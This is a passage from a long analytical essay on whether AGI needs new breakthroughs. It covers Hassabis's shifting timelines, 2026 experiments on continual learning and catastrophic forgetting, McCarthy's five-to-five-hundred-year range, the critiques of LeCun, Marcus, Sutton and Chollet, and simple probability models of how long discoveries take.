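Money is a firmer limit. The four largest technology companies raised their capital spending by about 80% in 2026. Three more years at that rate would bring it to more than $4 trillion a year, over a tenth of the American economy. Aschenbrenner thinks a computing cluster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion is close to the most anyone could afford. After the early 2030s, he thinks, spending could grow only about as fast as GDP, and the easy gains from specialised chips would be over. Better algorithms could get more out of the same budget, and OpenAI's record shows pretraining loss falling faster in 2026 than in earlier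 years. But Aschenbrenner also says that if the present expansion does not produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out".

The view that no breakthrough remains matters in practice only if known methods can succeed soon enough. If they need, say, eight more orders of magnitude of compute, they may take decades. That would be hard to distinguish from needing a new idea, and a new idea that saved a few orders of magnitude would help more than extra funding.

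### From benchmarks to whole jobs

Critics also doubt that high scores mean AI can do whole jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say scores can mislead because test designers often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, test designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch's researchers gave models some of their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to staff. The best models of October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) tested six models in a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

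Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at a business school, reaches a similar judgement in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and admits that this leaves out most actual jobs. Even by that standard, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It wrote six games for a tiny keyboard that has no public instructions and planned a business selling advance notice of park and water projects, but he found that it fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

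Employers' behaviour fits this picture. Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers and so not a representative sample. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study, says that only two companies had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation, while two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors. Contractors tend to do work a client can describe exactly and hand over, such as reviewing a contract. The Remote Labor Index consists of this kind of work. The rest of a job, which nobody has written down, has so far been harder to automate.

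People who think known methods suffice see this as one more gap that is closing. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch tried to automate his own work, and the AI failed every task. Eight months later the best models were meeting about two thirds of Epoch's marking criteria. Such scores do not show whether the last third will be as easy to meet as the first two thirds. The remaining failures may share a cause that more training of the same sort would not fix, such as an inability to learn on the job.

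Aschenbrenner argues instead that AI does not need to master every job. If models can do AI research, he says, they can solve the remaining problems themselves, and millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. On this view, breakthroughs may well remain between today's systems and AGI, but people would not have to make them.

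## The view that one or two breakthroughs remain

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and he expects it within a few years. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of DeepMind. According to *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted in Mint, he imagined DeepMind as a cross between the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor.

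### Even odds

Hassabis explained his position most fully at Davos in January 2026, in an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", meaning ideas on the scale of those that Google and DeepMind had produced over the previous decade. His example was the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models. He also often cites AlphaGo, which combined a neural network with a search through possible moves.

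He was sure that large models trained on broad data would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be enough on their own. He disagreed with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who sees such models as a dead end.

Hassabis's odds have shifted a little. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, in a transcript carried by Versolexis, he said that the laboratory split its effort equally between scaling and innovation, and that he was betting that both would be needed. In January he leaned the same way, but only "if you were to push me". By April, in Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, he put the chance that any big idea was missing at about 50-50, and thought that no more than two were.

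Given these odds, it makes sense to fund both kinds of work. Groves similarly built three kinds of plant for making bomb material because nobody could tell which would succeed. But each of his plants used a method physicists already understood, while half of DeepMind's effort goes into looking for a method.

Hassabis's list of missing abilities has also changed. In January 2025, in an interview published by Kantrowitz (2025) as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and complained that models were inconsistent. By April 2026 he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He no longer listed reasoning in general, presumably because the reasoning models that followed o1 had supplied much of it. That gap closed without an agreed breakthrough. The list still has four items, so if only one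 or two ideas are missing, at least one of them must solve more than one problem.

### Why a model cannot simply keep learning

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from new experience after training without losing what it knew. Current models lack it. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis described them as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, 2026).

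The difficulty comes from how a neural network stores knowledge. All of it sits in one shared set of parameters, or weights, and no fact has a place of its own. Training on new text changes the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

which moves every weight a small step, of size η, in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new text. The old text does not appear in this rule. To a first approximation, each step changes the loss on the old text by −η(∇L_old · ∇L_new). If the two gradients point broadly the same way, the model improves on the old text as well. If they conflict, it gets worse, and after enough steps the old ability is gone. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training escapes it by shuffling the data, so that every batch holds a little of everything. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

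*DYNA* (2026) lists the standard remedies for forgetting. One is replay, which mixes some of the original training examples with the new ones. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty proportional to Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the old value of a weight and Fᵢ measures how much the earlier tasks depend on that weight. The penalty protects important weights, but protecting more of them leaves the model less room to learn. A developer can also retrain from scratch on the old and new data together, which works but costs about as much as the first training run.

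Deployed systems mostly leave the weights alone and use substitutes. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant ones into the prompt. *DYNA* does a version of this by keeping new facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements. Because the model never changes, it cannot forget anything, but it also never gets better at anything. Long context means giving the model a very large prompt that holds everything it might need. Test-time training does change some weights while the model reads an input. In the version that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) examined, the weights go back to their old values before the next input, so the changes don't accumulate.

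Hassabis called these methods "duct tape" in the April interview. He compared the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to human working memory, which holds about seven digits. A million-token window is much larger, but he pointed out that live video fills it in about 20 minutes. At that rate, a month of continuous video would take about 2 billion tokens, about 200 times the capacity of a ten-million-token window. Even with unlimited storage, the system would have to find the few items relevant to each decision, and that search takes computation.

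He therefore sees memory as partly a matter of choosing what to keep, and suggests that a system should store only what matters, as the brain does. His doctoral research was on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that fits new memories into old knowledge, partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay in 2013 for DQN, a program that learned Atari games by replaying its successful attempts many times. Games are easier to learn than real-life tasks because the program can practise without limit and the score shows whether it did well.

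### What experiments in 2026 found

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues at Base Labs tested continual learning directly in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They wrote twenty invented facts, one after another, into the weights of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. One fact described a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small add-on to the network and merged it into the weights before training the next. Then they asked new questions about the first nineteen facts, including some that required the model to apply a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

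| How the researchers taught each fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 after the twentieth |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating answers written in advance by a copy of the model that could see the fact | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, corrected by such a copy | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples: rewordings, questions, consequences | 46% |

The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt, under a more generous marking scheme than the table's. Under the table's stricter marking, even the best method for changing the weights left the model answering fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly after only twenty facts.

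O'Neill and colleagues found that whether a model forgot an early fact depended mostly on how they taught the ten facts after it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early one by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the early fact itself made no clear difference. They also examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had once learned. In the typical case, the model kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the original sentence. Much of the knowledge was still there, but the model could no longer use it. That is more encouraging than erasure, because a method that restored access might recover a good deal.

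Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, using a slightly larger model of the same family. They trained it on three unrelated subjects, first tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology training. Only one of the eight finished with all three scores at or above where they began. In that method, the model learns each subject while staying close to its own previous answers.

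The same study also tested the opposite skill, replacing outdated knowledge. The researchers checked whether the model could learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 without damaging facts that had stayed the same. The methods that best preserved old knowledge struggled to replace it. Reinforcement learning handled the changes best, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. In a further test, where the model's earlier actions changed its situation, both written notes and weight updates helped, but success still fell as the sequence of tasks grew longer.

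No method was best in every case, and the researchers concluded that continual learning is not a single capability. If learning a skill, revising a fact and keeping track of a changing situation need different solutions, then continual learning may require several breakthroughs, or only a collection of engineering fixes.

Some of the work does look like engineering. Each step of training on new text slightly lowers the model's scores for words that the text does not contain. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers the model uses to score such words as possible next tokens. A one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups they tried, on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, while the eighth was unstable. Adding replay raised the figure to nearly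 80% for a model learning Korean. Editing the affected numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so the change has to be made during training. The change helps most when the new material uses only a small part of the vocabulary, and it does not settle how a model should decide what is worth learning.

Even a continual learning method that worked perfectly would undermine the checks companies make before relying on a model. They collect benchmark results, security reviews and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is the main drawback of continual learning while a model is in use, and a bigger one than the cost of computing. A model that changes every day would need some form of continuous testing.

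All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may behave differently. None of the papers presents the problem as solved, and Hassabis called it unsolved in April 2026. No laboratory appears to have announced a solution since then, though a laboratory that found one might well keep it secret.

### Planning and consistency

AlphaGo planned by trying a move in its internal copy of the game, predicting the reply, judging the resulting position, and repeating this many thousands of times before choosing. This worked because Go has exact rules, so the program knew what each move would do. Someone starting a company has no such rules and may wait years to learn whether an early decision was right. They plan hierarchically, choosing a few large stages, filling in the steps of the nearest one, and revising the stages when a step fails. Hassabis says that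 current systems handle short-term goals much better than long-term ones. He expects some help from AlphaGo's search methods, which DeepMind is revisiting for use with language models. Search still requires predicting the results of an action, so many researchers want AI to have a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave.

Scaling also has its best recent record on planning. AI systems could complete three-hour tasks months earlier than most forecasters had expected. If the length of the tasks they can complete keeps growing, planning over months might arrive without a new idea. This is not guaranteed, because a system can complete a three-hour task using what fits in its context window, but a year-long project would also need memory and learning on the job.

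Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean the absence of what he calls jagged intelligence. A DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet such models could still make elementary mistakes. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying that a system can do brilliantly on a question and fail when someone rephrases it slightly. Of the four problems, this one looks the least likely to depend on a single discovery. Developers have steadily reduced such errors for years, though it is hard to know whether they will ever eliminate them.

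### How the forecast moved

Hassabis's forecasts have moved in both directions, as the following table shows. He gave the first in his January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces the later ones to December 2025, and McDowell (2026) provides the transcript of a talk Hassabis gave at Stanford in May.

| When | Forecast | Dates it implies | Reported by |
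|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 | Observer |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
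| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

In April he said that his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years. Most of the forecasts in the table fit that, but those from the preceding winter were later, with the end of 2030 as the earliest date. The October forecast differs sharply from January's, but its dates fall inside the range he gave in January 2025. He may have been unusually cautious for a few months and then gone back to his earlier view.

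No announced breakthrough explains the shift. In April he named much the same gaps as in January. In May he attributed the earlier date to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At Stanford he said that AI agents and their use of tools had become useful that year, and that several things he had thought "a bit further out" had already arrived. So existing methods had achieved more than he expected, even though he had said in April that the returns from scaling were somewhat smaller than at the start.

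Part of the change may be in tone. In May he also told an audience that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an era that AGI would transform. He admitted to Axios that he had chosen provocative words to push governments and economists to prepare. But the admission was only about his wording, and he gave the same date of about 2030 in plainer settings. In August, when he changed jobs, he told staff that AGI was "close at hand", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

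His stated standard for AGI has stayed the same and is stricter than most. In January he defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and he added control of a body. He said current systems were "nowhere near" this. In February he said his definition "has never changed", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), and in October he still spoke of the full cognitive range of the human brain.

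Gary Marcus, who shares the definition, thinks the dates cannot both be right. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he compared Hassabis's January and May forecasts, agreed with the January one, and predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade. The two ranges overlap only at 2031. It is hard to see why Hassabis would expect a system to go from nowhere near Einstein's creativity to matching it in three years unless he also expected a new idea or very large gains from existing ones.

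### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing that kind of creativity by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives this version in its account of the October profile. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same profile, instead describes a system with knowledge up to 1901 that must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

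The two versions of the test require different discoveries. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A system trained up to that year would start with the central physical idea and have to find the mathematics that completed it. A system trained only up to 1901 would have to find special relativity itself. AI has solved many open problems in mathematics since Hassabis first described the test, but people had already stated those problems, and he wants a system that can come up with the important question.

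The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a large model, so a system might fail only because it had too little training text. Success would show creativity in physics, but his full definition also requires planning, learning on the job and control of a body.

### From counts to dates

If breakthroughs arrive independently at a steady average rate of r per year, the wait for each one has a mean of 1/r years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1/r years. The means add, and because the waits are independent, the squares of the standard deviations add too. The total wait for k breakthroughs therefore has a mean of k/r years and a standard deviation of √k/r years.

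Hassabis's examples give a rough value for r. DQN dates from 2013, AlphaGo from 2016 and the transformer from 2017, which makes three breakthroughs in about thirteen years, or slightly less than one every four years. Counting the reasoning models of 2024 as a fourth would raise the rate to one every three and a quarter years. At one every four years, a single breakthrough takes four years on average, with a standard deviation of four years, and two take eight years, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The chance that both arrive within three years is 17%.

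His forecasts imply the following rates, taking the middle of each range as the average wait and leaving no time for engineering afterwards.

| Forecast | Average wait | Rate if one is missing | Rate if two are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 7.5 years | One every 7.5 years | One every 3.75 years |
| May 2026 | About 4 years | One every 4 years | One every 2 years |
| October 2026 | 2.5 years | One every 2.5 years | One every 15 months |

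The January forecast is consistent with two missing breakthroughs arriving at about the historical rate. The October forecast would require them to arrive three times as fast. More researchers, more money, or AI systems that do research could raise the rate, but nobody has yet shown that they have tripled it for breakthroughs of this size.

Hassabis's forecast makes more sense given his even odds that scaling is enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea is missing, a 25% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that two are. If breakthroughs arrive once every four years on average, the chance of having every necessary idea within three years is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.17, or about 68%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the possibility that no breakthrough is needed. He can reasonably expect AGI soon while believing that big ideas come slowly, but only because he gives scaling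 a good chance of being enough.

The narrowness of the range suggests the same thing. If two discoveries arrived at random with an average total wait of 2.5 years, the standard deviation would be 1.8 years, and a careful forecaster would hardly say "two to three". A standard deviation of half a year would require about 25 small advances arriving at ten a year, which describes steady engineering. People do not usually choose their words with this much statistical care, but it is odd to predict the arrival of an unknown idea to within a year.

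Engineering time would lengthen all these waits. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and GPT-3 appeared three years later. At the same pace, a comparable design found in 2027 would reach the GPT-3 stage in 2030, after the end of Hassabis's latest range. An idea that developers could add to existing models, as they added reinforcement learning for reasoning, would take much less time.

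Other researchers who expect a missing piece have been more cautious about dates. In interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away and that agents lacked continual learning, among other things. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years. Neither said how many ideas were missing, and both spoke before the fast progress of 2026. If two were missing, Karpathy's decade would imply one breakthrough every five years, close to the historical rate.

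A crash programme could help in this situation even if it could not speed up any single breakthrough. If two known gaps each take four years on average to close and one team works on them in turn, the expected wait is eight years. If separate teams work on both at once, it falls to six. Further money would help mainly by speeding up each team. Hassabis, however, said at Stanford that he would have liked to build AGI in a shared research institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, even if that meant it arrived perhaps ten years later.

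## The view that an unknown number of discoveries remain

Unlike Hassabis, John McCarthy thought nobody could say how many ideas were missing. McCarthy gave artificial intelligence its name and founded Stanford's AI laboratory. In notes he drafted in December 1972 to persuade DARPA to keep funding the work, he wrote that nobody could say how far away human-level intelligence was, because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He thought the field needed at least one stroke of genius. If one was enough, the rest might take only a few years, but many successive discoveries might be needed. He therefore put the wait at between five and five hundred years.

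Five months later, in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that no one understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He compared the difficulty to designing an artificial animal from DNA that would have chosen properties and breed true. He distinguished problems within "development range" from those outside it, an idea close to Levin and Maas's runway. He placed vision as good as a person's outside the range, but thought vision good enough for factories, weapons and cars was probably within it. If he had self-driving cars in mind, the development took more than forty years, since the public could not ride in a driverless taxi until 2020.

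In his best-known remark on the subject, from 1977, McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins" and three tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. The remark appears in an article quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who checked old AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. McCarthy was joking about the figures but serious about the order. Three tenths of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $39 billion a year in today's American economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending nearly nineteen times that in 2026, on AI and much else. The industry therefore has many times the money McCarthy asked for, but doesn't know whether it has the scientific insight he put first.

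McCarthy had once been more hopeful. Muehlhauser cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser found no use of the five-to-five-hundred range before 1977 and guessed that McCarthy had begun as an optimist like his colleagues. He had changed his mind by 1972.

McCarthy (2004) repeated the range unchanged in the slides for a talk. He said that computers a thousand times faster, more facts in Cyc (a hand-built database of common sense), or bigger neural networks would not be enough, and that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

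McCarthy attached no probabilities to his range. One reading is that every doubling of the wait was equally likely, so the chance of success within t years is ln(t/5)/ln(100). The median wait is then 50 years, which gives even odds of AGI by 2022. Someone who had kept the 1972 range, and had since learned only that AGI had not arrived, would now give it about an 8% chance of arriving in the next ten years. By giving the same range again in 2004, McCarthy implied that three decades of research had not brought the goal measurably closer.

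McCarthy's "no" to bigger neural networks looks doubtful now. GPT-4 used between 2,000 and 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and language models of that size could do much of what the slides list as missing. They accept new facts, know ordinary things about dogs, and can say what would have happened if another car had come over the hill. But they depended on the transformer, which did not exist in 2004, so he was right that something new had to come first.

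### Why the count is so fragile

The number of missing discoveries depends partly on how a person divides up the problem. In the late 1990s McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, listed seven unsolved problems:

- knowledge of the everyday world
- languages that can express what a person or robot could learn about it
- "elaboration tolerance", the ability to take in a new fact without starting again
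- nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions
- reasoning about contexts
- introspection
- the effects of actions

He doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each. A program built on logic would probably need only three mechanisms, and particular functions could handle the rest. Language models have partially solved most of the seven through training on a single task, predicting the next token.

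Breakthroughs that have already happened are just as hard to count. The transformer can count as one breakthrough or several, because it combined attention, a method that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more than others, with techniques for training deep networks that researchers had published over the preceding three years. Reasoning models look like engineering if judged by their ingredients, which were all old. But François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine intelligence, called the results of OpenAI's o3 model a genuine breakthrough when he saw them in December 2024. A forecaster who accepts his judgement will expect more breakthroughs than one who does not, even if they agree about what the next systems will be able to do.

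The number of remaining discoveries also depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis wants a system that can match the greatest scientists and control a body, which may require discoveries in robotics that an AI limited to office work would not need. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 separate constraints, drawn from anthropology, law and economics as well as AI research. It concludes that no single new design or increase in computing power can satisfy them all, because progress on one does not carry over to the others. But the 23 constraints are not a count of missing discoveries, since some may need no scientific advance and one advance may satisfy several. The paper's case that the constraints are separate rests on a philosophical argument about levels of description, and the success of next-token prediction on McCarthy's list is a reason to doubt that separate constraints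 need separate mechanisms.

There are also problems nobody has stated. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists learning from limited data, coping with situations unlike the training data, and forgetting, but notes that the list is not exhaustive. McCarthy used a physics exam question to explain why such lists stay open. Students must find the height of a building with a barometer, and the expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. A student could instead drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, measure its shadow and the building's, or offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can decide in advance which facts will matter. The bomb's builders could not do so for plutonium either, even though they knew what a working bomb would do.

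Some simple mathematics shows what it means not to know the number. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and each has a chance q of being the last one AGI needs. The chance of having them all within t years is then

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−qrt)

and the average wait is 1/(qr) years. Take the rate of one every four years that Hassabis's examples suggest. If q is one half, the average wait is 8 years and the chance of finishing within three years is 31%. If q is one tenth, the average wait is 40 years and the chance is 7%. So an unknown number of discoveries does not have to mean a distant date.

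Under this rule, a breakthrough that turns out not to be the last leaves the expected wait unchanged. A field can advance for decades without giving a forecaster any reason to predict an earlier date, which may be why McCarthy gave the same range in 1972 and 2004. The rule also makes it hard to judge a crash programme. If money tripled the rate of discovery, the average wait would fall from 8 years to less than 3 in the first case and from 40 years to about 13 in the second, but the government paying for it would not know which case it was in.

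### What today's critics think is missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether the scaling laws will continue to hold at the largest sizes from whether the abilities that scaling brings will ever add up to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Richard Sutton and François Chollet focus their doubts mostly on the second question, and each has his own idea of what current systems lack.

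LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models. He thinks a system that learns from text learns about the world only indirectly. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). A large language model trains on a similar amount, some 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. By this estimate, a child receives as much data through sight in four years as nearly all public text contains. The comparison probably exaggerates what a child learns from sight, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and blind children also learn to reason.

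LeCun's alternative predicts an abstract description of what will happen next, instead of the next word or pixel. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a later scene. A third predicts the later list from the earlier one and any action taken in between, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. The system can therefore ignore details nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and can plan by trying out actions in its model. Training must also keep the networks from giving every scene the same description, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned in this way from more than a million hours of video, followed by 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct a robot arm to pick up and put down unfamiliar objects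 in laboratories new to it, succeeding in roughly 65–80% of attempts.

One of LeCun's arguments against text prediction has fared badly. He argues that if every token carries a chance e of a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a METR result from May 2026 in which a model had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes. If such a task takes the model 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula implies that it makes a fatal mistake only about once in 450,000 tokens. More likely, few mistakes are fatal, because the model can run its program, see that it fails and try again.

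His main claim is about the physical world, and a robot could refute it. The robot would have to clear a table and load the dishwasher in a house it had never entered, as a ten-year-old can, using a controller that had learned chiefly from text. Claude Fable 5.2's success with a simulated robot partly meets this test, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. Leading models now train on images as well as text, so both sides might claim a success as support for their view.

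Marcus's objection concerns how neural networks generalise. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put 0 at the end. A person soon sees that the rule is to copy each digit. Marcus concluded that intelligence needs symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything and rules that apply whatever the variables stand for. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbols and with explicit models of the world that a program can consult and update.

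In June 2025 Marcus discussed a study by researchers at Apple of a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The reasoning models of the time solved small versions but almost always failed with ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, even though the procedure is the same. Critics replied that writing out a thousand moves is a poor test of reasoning, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle at any size. Marcus sees the use of such programs as support for his view, because the program is symbolic software and carries out the moves reliably.

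This makes his position difficult to refute, because nearly every commercial system can now write and run code. A fair test would take those tools away. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without using other software. These results are good evidence that networks can reason in mathematics without separate symbolic machinery, though they do not show that networks do so reliably everywhere.

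In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing long programs without bugs, turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Progress since then has been fastest in programming and mathematics. Success on the rest may depend on consistency, because several of the tasks allow no invented facts.

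Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text of people who believe in scaling, yet he told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He thinks they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. Sutton helped to develop the mathematics of this kind of learning in the 1980s. An agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from a situation s. When it acts, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, it updates the estimate by the rule

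V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where γ makes later rewards count for less and α sets the size of the step. The bracket measures how far things turned out better or worse than expected. The agent needs no teacher, because it can compare its estimate with what happens next, and it can go on learning for as long as it operates. A deployed language model may predict an event wrongly, but it does not adjust its weights when the event turns out differently.

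Reasoning models blur this contrast, since developers train them on the results of their own attempts. In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, treated such systems as early steps towards agents that learn mainly from experience, and thought that existing technology was a strong enough foundation for them. That is a milder position than "dead end" suggests. In 2022 Sutton and two colleagues in Alberta also published a research programme of twelve steps, which begins with continual learning in very simple settings. It comes fairly close to the road map that Levin and Maas wanted, but the first few steps are still research problems, and it is not clear that hiring a thousand engineers would speed them up.

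His claim would be wrong if a language model kept improving at a real job for months after its release by learning from its own successes and failures through methods already in use. The continual learning experiments of 2026 showed nothing close to that, though they used small models.

Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good making a similar argument in 1962. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978 at a cost of about $500 million. If he and Sutton are right, the unknown discoveries all come at the beginning, and money becomes useful once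 they are made. Language models are evidence against this order, because they won gold medals in mathematics without first acquiring anything like a squirrel's ability to find its way around a garden.

Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill at a particular task proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero, and after four years of scaling, GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more compute. Chollet suggested that o3 did better because it searched for a solution to each new puzzle, in effect writing a small program in words. His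 own company is trying to combine neural networks with an explicit search for programs.

He published a harder version of ARC in March 2025. Models first scored in the low single digits and passed the average person's score of about 60% within a year. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The leading models scored below 1% when it appeared, while people could finish every game. Models took five years to beat the first version and about one to beat the second, so a score from March 2026 is a poor guide to models released since.

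Chollet says AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In the spring of 2026 he could still invent one. But the results on earlier versions of his test also support his opponents, since engineering on existing models solved each puzzle he had thought would need something different. Chollet can reply that o3 was different from those existing models.

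People who expect such discoveries to take a long time often add that only human researchers can make them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that progress on world models, or on combining neural networks with symbolic methods, will need creative leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. AI's recent results in mathematics weaken this premise, but they answered questions that people had already posed, and McCarthy thought AI research lacked a full statement of its problems.

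### One cheap idea

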